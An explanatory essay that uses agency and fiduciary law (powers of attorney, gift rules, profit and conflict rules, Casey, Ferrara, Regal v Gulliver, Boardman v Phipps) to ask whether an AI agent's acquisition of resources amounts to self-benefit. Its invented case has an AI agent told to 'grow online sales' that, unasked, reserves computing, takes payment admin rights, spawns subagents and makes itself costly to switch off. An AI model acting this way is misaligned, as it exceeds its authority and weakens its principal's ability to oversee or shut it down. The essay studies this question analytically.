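# Is an AI agent's acquisition of resources and power a form of self-benefit?

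## What is the comparison between AI agents and self-dealing fiduciaries?

People often authorize others to act for them, such as a relative to sell a house, a lawyer to sign a settlement or an employee to order stock. The person given this power may use it for their own ends, and private law (the law of dealings between individuals and firms) has developed rules over centuries to limit that risk. Firms now give similar work to AI systems that can spend money, hold passwords and start other programs. Such a system might acquire more money, computing power or access than its work needs, which resembles an employee using their position to enrich themselves. Whether the comparison holds depends on what it would mean for an AI system to gain anything.

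### The legal terms

The person who hands over the work is the principal, and the person who takes it on is the agent. If Ana asks her brother Ben to sell her car, Ana is the principal and Ben is her agent. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential statement of US agency law, both of them must agree to the arrangement, and Ben must act on Ana's behalf and subject to her control. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model instruction for juries in US federal courts, allows for unpaid agents and oral agreements, so a phone call could be enough.

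Ben is also a fiduciary, meaning someone whom the law binds to use entrusted power for another's benefit. He has to look for the best price for Ana, even if he would rather do a friend a favour. DeMott and Tan (2025), in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine*, treat this duty as part of what agency is, and it can apply regardless of what the two parties wrote down. Among other things, the American Law Institute's rules forbid an agent to take a material benefit from a third party through the position, to compete with the principal, or to use the principal's property for the agent's own purposes. The rules make no exception for a benefit that causes the principal no loss. To keep such a benefit, an agent must disclose the material facts and get the principal's consent to a specific transaction or a specified type of transaction, so general permission to "do whatever you think best" is not enough.

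An agent has a conflict of interest when something other than the principal's interest tends to sway the agent's judgement. If Ben's wife wants the car, Ben has a conflict, though he may still sell it to a stranger at a fair price. Self-dealing is using entrusted power in a transaction from which the agent personally gains, as when Ben sells the car to himself at a price he has picked. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give a commercial example of disloyal gain. A principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and the agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference.

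These duties govern how an agent uses its power, while the extent of that power is a separate matter, which lawyers call authority. The usual difficulty in setting an agent's authority is that nobody can write complete instructions. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document by overnight mail but doesn't name a carrier. The agent may choose one, because authority extends to what the agent reasonably understands the task to require. If the principal has set a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, a $95 courier is probably within the agent's authority even if the post office charges $75. An agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50.

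Principals can also confer general authority by using broad words. Ana might sign a power of attorney (a document that appoints an agent) letting Ben do anything she could do, and Ben could then pay her bills and deal with her bank. But some powers need an express grant, meaning specific words that confer the named power, because the law will not infer them from general authority. Under the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model statute for US states drafted by NCCUSL, a national body of law commissioners, Ben could not give away Ana's car unless the document granted him a power to make gifts.

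### AI agents and their goals

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses "AI agent" for a system with the technical capacity to plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Developers typically build such a system by adding software to a language model so that it can break a task into steps, store information and operate outside tools. If asked to arrange a holiday abroad, the system would compare destinations, draw up an itinerary and book the flights. It can also make payments if it has the user's credentials.

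Broad instructions to an AI agent leave the same sort of gaps as the overnight letter, but much larger ones. Kolt considers a user who tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting from $100,000. The user has not said which platform to use, which transactions the agent may enter into or how it may market the goods. Agency law offers a detailed body of rules for filling such gaps.

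The law does not currently regard AI software as an agent. Kolt reports an apparent consensus on this point and quotes an official comment to the Restatement, under which computer programs are, "at present", instrumentalities of the people who use them. DeMott and Tan likewise caution that the legal definition need not fit everything that people in commerce call an agent. The law has good reasons for this distinction. As Riedl and Desai point out, software does not agree to serve and cannot face financial or criminal penalties for misconduct, as a human agent can. The comparison with fiduciaries is therefore an analogy. Its practical use would be in deciding how to read the instructions that people give to AI agents, and how developers should build AI agents to interpret them, neither of which requires a program to be legally liable for breach of trust.

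An AI agent might gather resources that nobody asked it to gather because they are useful for its task. Acquiring them would then be an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues as a means, rather than a final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. A student who wants to be a doctor, for example, takes chemistry whether or not she enjoys it. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue the same means. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, associates the idea mainly with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. He lists self-preservation, resources and information as proposed examples, and regards all of them as ways of having or increasing power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would serve many of his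 own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim, but he too doubts how much behaviour it can predict. The comparison with fiduciaries needs only a modest version of it, on which an AI agent with a harmless task could have some reason, without anything like greed, to collect the things that a dishonest human agent collects.

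### The argument

Put together, the law of agency and the theory of instrumental goals suggest an argument in three steps:

1. The law withholds some powers from a general grant of authority because using them could benefit the agent.
2. An AI agent that acquires resources beyond its task benefits itself.
3. So authority to acquire such resources should not be inferred from a broad instruction.

If the argument works, an AI agent may stockpile computing power or collect passwords only if the firm using it specifically permits this, much as Ana would have to mention gifts. An instruction to raise the firm's sales would not be enough.

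The first step is a claim about why the law has its rule on gifts, and someone could accept the rule but reject this explanation. If lawmakers withhold the power for some other reason, the analogy has to rest on that reason, however AI agents behave. The conclusion could also be true even if the argument fails. A firm can object to an unnecessary purchase simply because it wastes the firm's money, without any view on whether the buyer benefited.

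The second step is harder to pin down. Kolt observes that self-interest is the primary cause of agency problems with human agents, but he found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue it. Earlier legal scholars ruled out self-interest in computers. Kolt quotes Margaret Jane Radin, a law professor, who remarked that computers "do not embezzle", and he notes that such remarks date from decades before the current technology. Whether Radin's remark answers the second step depends on which of three meanings "benefits itself" has.

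It could mean that the agent gains title, in the sense that it owns more than it did before. The agent who overcharged for the widgets gained title to $1,000. Radin's remark has most force in this sense, because embezzlement is an offence against property. An AI agent that cannot own anything cannot enrich itself in this way.

Self-benefit could instead mean that the agent's welfare improves. If Ben drives Ana's car to the seaside for a weekend without asking, he owns nothing new when he gets back, but he has had a nicer weekend at her expense. An AI agent can gain in this sense only if it is the kind of thing that can be better or worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether it is, and the question has little to do with what assets are held in its name.

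Or it could mean that the agent is better able to get its way. Leverage here means an agent's practical ability to achieve its aims, including against the principal's wishes, regardless of who owns the means. For example, a bookkeeper may be the only person in the office with the passwords and the only one who understands the accounts. She owns none of it, and may even be worse off because she can never take a holiday, but her employer will find it very hard to overrule or dismiss her.

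A human agent who gains in one of these three ways usually gains in the others too. Someone who pockets $1,000 owns it, will probably enjoy it and can do more with it, so it seldom matters which of these gains the rule against pocketing it is meant to prevent. An AI agent could make any one of these gains without the others, which creates a problem that the argument's wording hides. If the first premise is true only of title and the second only of leverage, the conclusion does not follow, even though each premise is true in its own sense. Repairing the argument would require showing that the law's reason for withholding powers extends to whichever kind of gain an AI agent can actually make.

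All three senses concern gain to the agent, but much of the writing on AI agents and loyalty concerns gain to someone else. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who wants an item for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a company's secret instructions conflict with the user's, and concludes that an AI agent can be helpful to its user and disloyal at the same time. This problem is serious but familiar, since the party that profits is a company. It leaves open whether the AI agent itself can gain.

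### An invented case

In a simple hypothetical case, a firm gives its AI agent $50,000 and the instruction "grow online sales". The agent reserves $20,000 of computing in the firm's name. It obtains administrator rights over the firm's payments, starts ten subordinate agents to share the work, and becomes the only way the firm pays its suppliers. The firm owns everything, including the computing reservation, the accounts and what remains of the $50,000.

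AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt describes, could already start subagents to help with its tasks. None of the four steps is clearly unrelated to the instruction. Extra computing could run price tests, subordinate agents could each handle a product line, and suppliers who are paid promptly tend to deliver promptly. But the firm mentioned none of these steps, and some of them would immediately raise questions of authority if a human agent took them. Under the American Law Institute's rules, for example, an agent may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority is what an outsider reasonably infers from the principal's own conduct.

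Whether the firm authorised the steps is a separate question from whether the agent gained by them. The agent owns nothing, and an auditor would find no missing money. We can't tell whether its welfare improved, because the facts don't include whether this system can be better or worse off. Leverage seems a more plausible gain, since the firm cannot now pay its suppliers without the agent, and switching it off would cost far more than it would have on the first day. But if the agent aims only at the firm's sales, one could reply that this leverage is just the capacity to do its job, which is what the firm spent the $50,000 to get.

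A marketing manager who took the same four steps as the AI agent would also own nothing new. Some employers would still say that she had benefited greatly, because she had made herself impossible to dismiss. Others would say that she had been given a vague job and had simply done it. The suspicious employers can identify a motive, since she has a salary to negotiate and a position to protect. The AI agent has no salary, and it is unclear whether it has anything to protect apart from the task, so it is also unclear whether it has gained anything.

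## Do express-grant rules exist because agents might enrich themselves?

The first step of the argument is that lawmakers withhold some powers from a general grant of authority because an agent could use them for personal gain. NCCUSL explained the rules of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act in an official commentary, and judges have explained why they refuse to read a power to make gifts into broadly worded documents. Personal gain appears in both sets of reasons, but it explains less than the argument needs.

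### The acts that need an express grant

Suppose Ana's power of attorney lets Ben do everything she could do. Under section 201(a) of the Act, he still needs her express grant of power for seven specific acts, and for an eighth in states that choose to include it.

| Act that needs an express grant | Effect on Ana | Who could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Create, amend, revoke or terminate a trust during her lifetime | Her property may go to different people, or on different terms | Whoever the new terms favour |
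| Make a gift | She loses the property and gets nothing back | The recipient |
| Create or change rights of survivorship | A different person may take jointly owned property when she dies | The surviving co-owner |
| Create or change a beneficiary designation | A different person may receive, say, her life insurance | The person named |
| Delegate Ben's authority | Somebody she did not choose handles her affairs | Nobody need gain |
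| Waive her right to a survivor's annuity | She gives up payments due to her after another person's death | Often that other person, whose own payments may rise |
| Exercise fiduciary powers that she is able to delegate | Ben does a job that she holds on trust for others | Nobody need gain |
| Disclaim property (optional) | She turns down, say, an inheritance | Whoever is next in line |

None of these acts has to benefit Ben. Six of them could, because each can move value to somebody and he might arrange to be that person. The other two don't move value to anybody. For example, if Ana is the trustee of a fund for her niece, an express grant might let Ben run the fund in her place, but the property in it isn't Ana's.

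Delegation is a harder case for the argument. Suppose Ben moves abroad and hands Ana's affairs to a friend. Nothing has left Ana's estate and Ben is no richer, but Ana chose Ben and has never met the friend, who might make an expensive mistake. Under section 114(g), an agent with authority to delegate is not liable for such a mistake if he took care in selecting and monitoring the other person, so Ana could bear the loss. That is a good reason to ask her first, even if Ben gains nothing by delegating.

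NCCUSL gives one reason for the whole list, the risk these acts pose to the principal's property and estate plan (her arrangements for what happens to her property when she dies). The standard form that accompanies the Act includes a similar warning. The principal has to initial each of these powers separately, which makes her less likely to grant one by accident. This reason applies to any loss, whoever profits. If Ben gives Ana's car to a charity, she loses as much as if he had taken it for himself.

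The preface gives some support to the other reading, because NCCUSL describes the list there as one of several safeguards against abuse. A bank that receives a properly acknowledged power of attorney generally has to accept it, and doesn't have to investigate what the agent is doing. The drafters therefore tried to protect principals earlier, when they sign the document. Agents who abuse their power often do it to enrich themselves, so fear of self-enrichment is probably a large part of the explanation for the rule on gifts. But an honest agent with poor judgement could also wreck an estate plan, and the requirement protects Ana from him too.

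### A separate rule for the agent's own gain

Section 201(b) directly limits how agents can benefit themselves, even when the principal has granted a power to make gifts. Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent who is not the principal's ancestor, spouse or descendant may not use that power to give himself, or anyone he has a legal duty to support, an interest in the principal's property.

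Ben is Ana's brother, so this restriction applies to him. If Ana grants him a general power to make gifts, he may give her car to a neighbour, but he can't give it to himself or to his own young daughter. Ana's husband would not face the same restriction. NCCUSL gives the example of a spouse with an express power to make gifts who continues the family's annual gifts, as the principal expected.

The exemption would be odd if the drafters had mainly wanted to stop agents from enriching themselves, since spouses and children often have the best opportunities to do so. In the comment on agents' duties, NCCUSL observes that most agents under powers of attorney are family members. They have built-in conflicts of interest because they own property jointly with the principal or expect to inherit from her. A strict ban on benefiting would disqualify many of the people principals want to appoint.

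Other parts of the Act also allow agents to benefit. Under section 114(d), an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable merely because he also benefits. The drafters acknowledge that this departs from the traditional common law, which required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Section 112 entitles agents to reasonable pay unless the principal decides otherwise. Under section 213, general authority includes the power to maintain the customary standard of living of the principal's spouse and children. A husband acting for his wife could therefore use her money to pay for the family's usual holidays, including his own trip, without any express power to make gifts.

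If an agent could never profit from anything he did, section 201(b) would be almost pointless. But most of section 201(a) would still make sense, because he could still give away the wrong things, disinherit the wrong people or hand his authority to someone incompetent.

### Acquisitions under general authority

If Ana wants Ben to acquire things for her, a general grant is enough. Under section 201(c), authority to do all the acts that a principal could do includes a long series of powers, many of which are set out in sections 203 to 209. Ben may buy or lease land and goods for Ana, open bank accounts, use credit cards and borrow money against her property. He may read her correspondence and hire lawyers, accountants and investment managers at her expense. If Ana is the sole owner of a business, he may decide what it makes, where it operates and how it hires its staff, and he may invest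 more of her capital in it.

Ben needs an express grant to give away Ana's land, but he needs only general authority to accept a gift of land for her.

The drafters' stated reason, risk to the principal's property, doesn't fully account for this division. Section 207 lets an agent with general authority trade commodity futures and options, and Ben could lose more of Ana's money that way than he would be likely to give away. Most of the acts in section 201(a) cause property to leave the principal's estate, or to go to someone else at her death, with nothing received in exchange. Selling the car is within Ben's general authority because Ana gets the price. So the Act mainly guards against property leaving the estate, and contains little about property entering it. The pattern has exceptions, since delegation needs an express grant although it disposes of no property, and payments to support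 the family don't need one.

Ben still can't buy whatever he likes. Section 114 requires him to act in good faith and in line with Ana's reasonable expectations, so far as he knows them, and otherwise in her best interest. If he borrowed heavily to fill her garage with vintage motorcycles, a court could find that he had breached these duties. He would have misused a power he had, whereas an agent who makes an unauthorised gift never had the power to make it. Under the Act, a principal can complain about excessive buying, but normally as a misuse of authority rather than a lack of it. This difference matters because the argument about AI agents concludes that they lack authority to acquire resources beyond their task.

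### The gifts in *Casey*

Courts restricted gifts by agents well before the Act existed, and self-dealing is more prominent in their opinions. In *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991), the Fourth Circuit heard an appeal about a son who gave away his mother's property.

Olive Casey lived in Virginia and had three sons. In December 1973 she signed a power of attorney appointing one of them, Robert. It authorised him to lease, sell, convey or mortgage her property "for such consideration as he may deem advantageous", where consideration means what the other side gives in exchange. Another clause let him do anything she could do herself, but the document did not mention gifts. The following year the family adopted a plan to reduce estate tax. Olive's husband transferred land to the three sons and to trusts for seven grandchildren, and Olive gave up her legal claim to each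 parcel. She later developed Alzheimer's disease, and her husband died in June 1982.

Robert continued the plan with his mother's own property. The United States Tax Court's *Estate of Casey v. Commissioner* (1989), the first decision in the case, gives the sums. In December 1982 he paid each of the ten recipients $1,400 from Olive's bank account, $14,000 in all. In July 1983 he gave them land worth $47,360 in equal shares and wrote them cheques totalling $50,000. Olive died that September. The gifts add up to $111,360, and as one of the ten recipients Robert probably received about $11,000.

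Nobody accused Robert of fraud. The family's dispute was with the Internal Revenue Service. If Robert had no authority to make the gifts, Olive could have taken them back, so the property still counted as hers when she died. The Tax Court sided with the family because it thought Robert had continued his mother's usual practice, but the Fourth Circuit reversed.

Judge Phillips, who wrote the majority opinion, thought that Virginia's highest court might well adopt a flat rule against reading an unrestricted power to make gifts into a formal document that did not expressly grant one. He justified the rule by pointing to the "manifold opportunities and temptations for self-dealing" that a general power of attorney creates. This strongly supports the first step of the argument. Yet Phillips also accepted "without question" that Robert's intentions were honourable, and still ruled against the estate.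 The rule he had in mind is prophylactic, meaning that it bars a whole class of acts, including honest ones, to prevent abuse that is hard to detect. He expected it to discourage temptation and avoid some destructive lawsuits over fraud.

The majority had several other grounds:

- A principal who does want her agent to make gifts can easily have a clause added, so the rule costs her little.
- Skilled lawyers usually draft formal documents of this kind, and courts can assume that they wrote down everything the principal intended. Olive's document covered sale, lease and mortgage in specific terms. Phillips called the absence of gifts a "glaring omission".
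- A gift brings nothing in return, which makes it the most dangerous kind of transfer for any principal.
- Olive's power of attorney was durable, meaning that it stayed in force after she lost mental capacity. She could no longer watch what Robert did or revoke his authority.

Of the five grounds, only temptation depends on the agent's gain. If Robert had given everything to a museum, the other four would have applied just as strongly.

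The majority's interpretation of the sweeping clause is also relevant to AI agents, since people often give them similarly broad instructions. Phillips read the clause as giving Robert only the incidental powers he needed for the tasks Olive had specifically assigned him. That reading limits broad language to what the job requires, and it would apply even to an agent with nothing to gain.

The third judge, Kiser, agreed with the outcome in a separate opinion. He accepted that Virginia would probably adopt a flat rule, but he would not have overturned the lower court's finding that Olive intended Robert to have the power. The flat rule was therefore the only ground that all three judges endorsed. This counts in favour of the first step, although temptation was only part of their case for the rule.

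Phillips based the rule on *Fender v. Fender* (1985), a decision by the Supreme Court of South Carolina, another state in his court's region. Leroy Fender signed a general power of attorney in February 1982. Three weeks later his agent, James Fender, transferred 37.4 acres of Leroy's land to himself, along with a car and money from the bank. The court ordered him to return the property. To "avoid fraud and abuse", the judges barred an agent from making gifts "to himself or a third party" unless written evidence shows that the principal clearly intended to allow them.

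The facts of *Fender* fit the self-enrichment theory very well, but the Supreme Court of South Carolina wrote a wider rule than those facts required. The rule applies equally to gifts to strangers and charities, from which the agent would get nothing. Closing a loophole, such as an agent giving land to his wife and then living on it with her, would therefore not fully explain the rule's width. The simpler explanation is that the court also wanted to protect principals from losing property they had not chosen to give away.

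### How Virginia responded

The federal judges in *Casey* had to predict how Virginia's highest court would rule, because state law determined what Robert's document meant and no Virginia court had ruled on the question. Virginia's legislature answered it less than five months later, in a March 1992 statute that authorized agents with broad general powers to make gifts in keeping with the principal's history of giving.

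In *Estate of Ridenour v. Commissioner* (1994), the Fourth Circuit upheld gifts that an agent had made to himself and his family under a general power of attorney. James Ridenour held the power for his father Joseph, who had often made gifts to his family, partly to save tax. In March 1987, when Joseph was gravely ill, James wrote nine cheques for $9,500 each from his father's account to himself, his wife, his four children and his three grandchildren. Joseph died less than three weeks later. The court held that the new statute applied retroactively, and that the power of attorney and Joseph's past conduct showed he intended to let James make gifts. The law allowed James to enrich himself and his family because his father would probably have made the same gifts.

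Virginia later adopted the Uniform Act, but with a similar exception for gifts that match the principal's history. The Code of Virginia's *Authority that requires specific grant; grant of general authority* keeps the rule in section 201(b) despite this exception, so an agent who is not the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant still needs specific permission to benefit himself. Virginia's legislators therefore relaxed the rule about giving away the principal's property but kept the rule about the agent's own gain, which suggests that they regard the two as separate problems.

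The Supreme Court of Virginia also kept them separate in *Davis v. Davis* (2019). Dickey Davis, who was paralysed in an accident in 1993, gave his mother Agnes a power of attorney to "sell and convey" his property. In October 2013, when Dickey was close to death, she transferred most of his personal property to herself and all of his land to two of her other children. The property was worth over $2 million. Agnes testified that she wanted it in "safer hands". Dickey's will left much of his estate to the woman he had recently married.

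Under Virginia law, a court presumes fraud when an agent uses the principal's assets to benefit herself. The judges applied this presumption to the property Agnes took, but not to the land she gave her children. They struck down both sets of transfers because she had no authority to make gifts. Her power to "sell and convey" implied a sale at a proper price. The exception for past giving didn't help her, because the only clear gift in Dickey's past was $10,000 to his brother. So whether Agnes gained affected whether the court presumed fraud, but the gifts to her children failed even though she took nothing from them.

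### When the principal has granted the power

The New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Ferrara* (2006) shows that an agent with an express grant is still not free to help himself, so the express-grant requirement is not the law's main defence against self-enrichment. George Ferrara, a retired stockbroker, made a will in June 1999 that left his estate to the Salvation Army. In January 2000, seriously ill, he signed a power of attorney in favour of his brother John and his nephew Dominick. A typed addition let them make gifts to themselves "without limitation in amount". In the roughly three weeks before George died, Dominick transferred about $820,000 of his uncle's assets to himself, including IBM shares and some $300,000 in cash.

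The lower courts upheld the transfers because George had expressly authorised gifts of this kind. The New York Court of Appeals reversed, holding that an agent must use even an enlarged gift power in the principal's best interest, which under the New York statute means carrying out the principal's financial, estate or tax plans. Dominick said that George had wanted him to have everything. The court answered that "best interest" does not include such "unqualified generosity" to the agent, especially when it nearly impoverishes a man whose recent will left his money to charity. An express grant was therefore necessary but not sufficient. Dominick lost because he had a duty to serve his uncle's interests, which agents owe whether or not a power needs an express grant.

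An agent in New York can also benefit without a power to make gifts. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Maika* (2023), several children of Frank Maika held a power of attorney that did not permit gifts. By majority vote, they transferred his house to two of his children, one of whom was an agent, as payment for over seven years of care. The court's majority held that the agents had authority to do this even without a gift power, because the transfer was compensation for care Frank had received. Judge Troutman, in dissent, thought the agent who received a share might have been self-dealing and wanted a lower court to examine whether the transfer served Frank's interest.

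In *Matter of Rosenthal* (2025), New York's Appellate Division, Second Department, applied *Ferrara* to a gift to a charitable foundation. The day before her mother died, Erika Rosenthal, who was her mother's agent, transferred $2,360,406 from her mother's investment account to the family's foundation. The court doubted whether the gift clause explicitly covered the transfer, but upheld the transfer because undisputed evidence showed that the mother had intended it and that it was in her best interest. The court also restated the general rule that agents need specific authority to make gifts to third parties, just as they do to make gifts to themselves. It based its decision on what the mother wanted and did not ask whether Erika had gained.

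### Applying the categories to the AI agent

In the invented case, the firm gave its AI agent $50,000 and told it to grow online sales. The Act doesn't govern the AI agent, which is not an agent in law, but the Act's categories can still indicate which of the four steps in the case resemble acts that need an express grant.

Reserving $20,000 of computing looks like an ordinary purchase, since the firm gets computing capacity for its money. A human agent with general authority to run someone's business could make such contracts without further permission. The administrator rights over the firm's payments resemble the banking powers in section 208, under which an agent may change banking arrangements and use electronic payment authorisations. Becoming the only channel through which the firm pays its suppliers is harder to classify. The closest match is the power in section 209 to decide how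 a business operates, which is also part of general authority. A human agent who took any of these steps might be misusing their powers and might have to answer for a breach of duty, but none of the steps resembles a gift or a change to someone's inheritance.

Starting ten subordinate agents is the only step clearly on the list, because it passes the agent's authority on to others, though how much of the step counts is arguable. A subordinate that only drafts product descriptions looks more like hired help, which general authority covers. But one that can spend the firm's money or agree terms with suppliers is exercising authority that the firm gave to the first agent, so section 201(a) would require an express grant.

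This is a problem for the argument, because delegation is one of the two acts on the list that need not benefit anyone. It is the only step that needs an express grant, and the reason is unrelated to self-benefit. The steps that look most like accumulation don't need one. Lawmakers could still decide to treat AI agents more strictly, and other parts of fiduciary law may cover benefits that aren't property. But a firm would want a say in whether ten more programs can spend its money even if it were certain that none of them could gain anything.

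## Can a fiduciary gain without gaining property?

The rules about gifts mainly concern property that leaves the principal's estate. But an agent can also gain from the job without any change to the estate, as a bookkeeper does when only she has the passwords. Several rules of fiduciary law could apply to her, and they differ in what they treat as a benefit.

### Benefits in the Restatement

Sections 8.02 to 8.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement apply the general duty of loyalty in section 8.01 to particular kinds of conduct, and only one of those sections depends on the agent gaining something.

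| Section | What the agent must not do | Must the agent gain anything? |
|---|---|---|
| 8.02 | Acquire a material benefit from a third party through the position | Yes |
| 8.03 | Deal with the principal as an adverse party, or on behalf of one | No, the dealing is enough |
| 8.04 | Compete with the principal or help a competitor | No |
| 8.05 | Use the principal's property or confidential information for the agent's own purposes or a third party's | No, the purpose is enough |

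Section 8.02 is fairly narrow because it covers only benefits from a third party. If Ben takes $200 from a car dealer for choosing that dealer, he has plainly breached it. Its wording isn't limited to money, so a well-paid job at the dealership would probably count too. But if Ben arranges Ana's papers so that only he can find anything, he has made himself hard to replace without receiving anything from a third party.

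Section 8.05 is wider because it depends on purposes. Ben breaches it if he takes Ana's car to the seaside for a weekend, whether or not he enjoys the trip. He also breaches it if he tells a friend that Ana urgently needs cash so that the friend can negotiate a lower price for her house, even if Ben gets nothing in return. The same words could describe an AI agent that used its firm's servers for a project of its own, if an AI agent can have one.

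The rules also leave agents some room to improve their position. Under section 8.04, an agent may prepare during the agency to compete with the principal later, as long as the preparations aren't otherwise wrongful. A salesman could rent an office for his future firm, but he couldn't start selling to his employer's customers before he left his job.

The principal's consent can excuse all of this conduct. Under section 8.06, the agent must act in good faith when he asks for consent, and must disclose any facts that he knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement. If Ben wanted Ana to approve an arrangement that made him hard to replace, he would presumably have to tell her so.

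### The profit rule and the conflict rule

English judges divide a fiduciary's duty of loyalty into two closely related rules. Under the conflict rule, a fiduciary must avoid situations in which his own interest may conflict with his duty. Under the profit rule, he must hand over any profit he makes from his position, unless the principal gave informed consent for him to keep it.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), Lord Briggs uses an example to explain the limits of the profit rule. A director of a car manufacturer can keep what he wins betting on horses in his spare time, but an executive director of a racing stable can't keep winnings from bets based on what he learns at work unless the company has agreed to it.

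A fiduciary can break the rule against conflicts of interest without breaking the rule against profits, and vice versa. Suppose Ben sells Ana's car at a fair price to a company in which he owns shares, and the company makes no profit on it. Ben had a conflict of interest but made no profit. Or suppose he sells the car properly through an auction house, which sends him a $50 voucher as thanks. He did nothing wrong in selling the car, but the voucher belongs to Ana. As Briggs explains, a fiduciary may earn a profit through an authorised use of his powers and do wrong only by keeping it.

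The House of Lords' decision in *Regal (Hastings) Ltd v Gulliver* (1942) shows how strictly judges apply the profit rule. Regal owned a cinema and wanted to lease two more through a subsidiary. The owners of the two cinemas wanted the rent guaranteed, and Regal's directors were at first willing to guarantee it until the subsidiary had raised £5,000 in share capital. Regal could afford only £2,000 of this, and some of the directors became reluctant to give the guarantee. So in October 1935 four directors bought 500 shares each at £1 a share. Regal's solicitor, Garton, bought another 500, and the chairman, Gulliver, found outside investors for the last 500. About three weeks later they all sold at £3 16s. 1d. a share, and each of the four directors made a profit of about £1,400.

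The buyers had also acquired the shares in Regal, and under its new board the company sued the former directors and Garton. The lower courts rejected the claim, largely because the directors had acted in good faith and Regal couldn't have bought the shares they bought. The House of Lords ordered the four directors to pay. Lord Russell held that they were liable because they had made a profit through their position, regardless of whether they were honest or the company had suffered a loss. Lord Porter acknowledged that the buyers would in effect recover part of a price they had willingly paid, but he thought this made no difference.

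Regal's shareholders did arguably lose something. Lord Russell noted that the new plan left them with a smaller part of the price of the two cinemas than they would have received under the original one. But he didn't rely on this, and Lord Wright explained that judges avoid asking whether there was a loss because often only the fiduciary knows the relevant facts, and a court would have to guess what he would have done if he had not been tempted.

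Gulliver took part in the same decision as the other directors and steered 500 valuable shares to a friend and two companies in which he held minority stakes. The House of Lords found him not liable because he had made no profit himself, and there was no evidence that either company had distributed any of its gains to him. He may have earned gratitude that could help him in business, but the judges did not consider this. Garton did make a profit, but he kept it because he had bought his shares at his client's request. The other four could also have protected themselves by asking Regal's shareholders to approve the purchase.

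The principal clearly profited in *Boardman v Phipps* (also cited as *Phipps v Boardman*), which the House of Lords decided in 1966. A family trust owned 8,000 of the 30,000 shares in a struggling textile company. In December 1956, Thomas Boardman, the trust's solicitor, and Tom Phipps, one of the family, went to the company's annual meeting and tried unsuccessfully to get Phipps elected as a director. Boardman then suggested that the trust buy a controlling stake. Fox, an accountant and one of the trustees, refused to consider this "under any circumstances", so Boardman and Phipps bought almost all the remaining shares for themselves. They took control, sold parts of the business and made money for every shareholder, including the trust.

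Phipps's brother John, who was entitled to five eighteenths of the trust, sued for his share of their profits and won by three votes to two. The majority held that the two men had used information and an opportunity that came to them while they were acting for the trust. The trustees' informed consent would have been a defence, but the defendants had not shown that the trustees gave it. Fox testified that he was "only too glad" about the purchase, but he was one of three trustees, and another, an elderly widow, was senile. The trial judge allowed the two men their expenses and a generous sum for their work and skill. Hicks, in *Proprietary relief in Boardman v Phipps*, calls the case the leading illustration of how harsh, even unfair, the duty of loyalty can be.

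In *Rukhadze*, the UK Supreme Court declined to soften the rule. Three men had worked for businesses that were helping the family of a dead Georgian billionaire to recover his assets. They left in 2011 and later won the contract for themselves. The trial judge put their net profits at $179 million and let them keep a quarter for their work and skill, which left about $134 million to pay. They argued that they would have earned the same money if they had resigned earlier and avoided disloyalty. The court refused to consider what might have happened, partly because a less certain penalty would be a weaker deterrent.

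Lord Briggs and Lord Leggatt agreed about the result but disagreed about what such fiduciaries do wrong. For Briggs, a fiduciary can breach the duty to hand over a profit without having broken any other rule. Leggatt considers "profit rule" a misnomer, because there is nothing wrong with making a profit. In his view, the underlying duty forbids using the principal's property, information or opportunities for one's own benefit, or for any purpose outside one's authority, without informed consent.

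This disagreement matters for a fiduciary who gains no property. Under Briggs's profit rule she has nothing to hand over, but under Leggatt's version she may still have breached her duty by using the principal's assets for an unauthorised purpose. If an AI agent were a fiduciary, Leggatt's duty could apply to its use of a firm's computing resources even if the firm never lost ownership of anything. But the breach would be that the agent exceeded its authority, and nobody would need to show that it had benefited.

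The judges base both rules on human weakness. Briggs quotes an 1896 speech in which Lord Herschell based the rule on the danger that, "human nature being what it is", self-interest would sway a fiduciary at the expense of the people he was meant to protect. Herschell did not think the rule rested on morality. That danger is a good reason to apply a prophylactic rule to honest human agents, since any of them might be tempted. The same reason applies to AI agents only if something comparable can sway them.

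The conflict rule, as judges state it, covers more than financial interests. But its usual remedy is to make the fiduciary pay over a profit, which achieves nothing when his gain is a secure job. To deal with that kind of gain, a court has to stop or undo the act that secures it.

### Directors who defend their own positions

In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Unocal Corp. v. Mesa Petroleum Co.* (1985), a hostile bidder asked the courts to stop directors from using a company's resources to block its takeover. Mesa owned about 13% of Unocal, an oil company. In April 1985 it offered $54 a share in cash for another 37%, which would bring its stake to roughly half. It planned to acquire the remaining shares later in exchange for securities supposedly worth the same amount, which Unocal called "junk bonds". The offer pressured shareholders to accept the cash even if they thought the price too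 low, because the securities they would get later might be worth less.

Unocal's bankers told the board that the company was worth more than $60 a share. The directors rejected the bid and decided that, if Mesa obtained the shares it wanted, Unocal would buy the remaining 49% for debt securities with a face value of $72 a share. Every shareholder except Mesa could take part. Mesa sued, and the lower court blocked the plan because it excluded Mesa, but the Delaware Supreme Court allowed it.

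Unocal would carry the new debt and own whatever shares it bought. The directors could sell their own shares to the company, but only on the same terms as every other shareholder except Mesa. Their personal gain was that they would probably remain directors, and the six insiders among them might keep their jobs.

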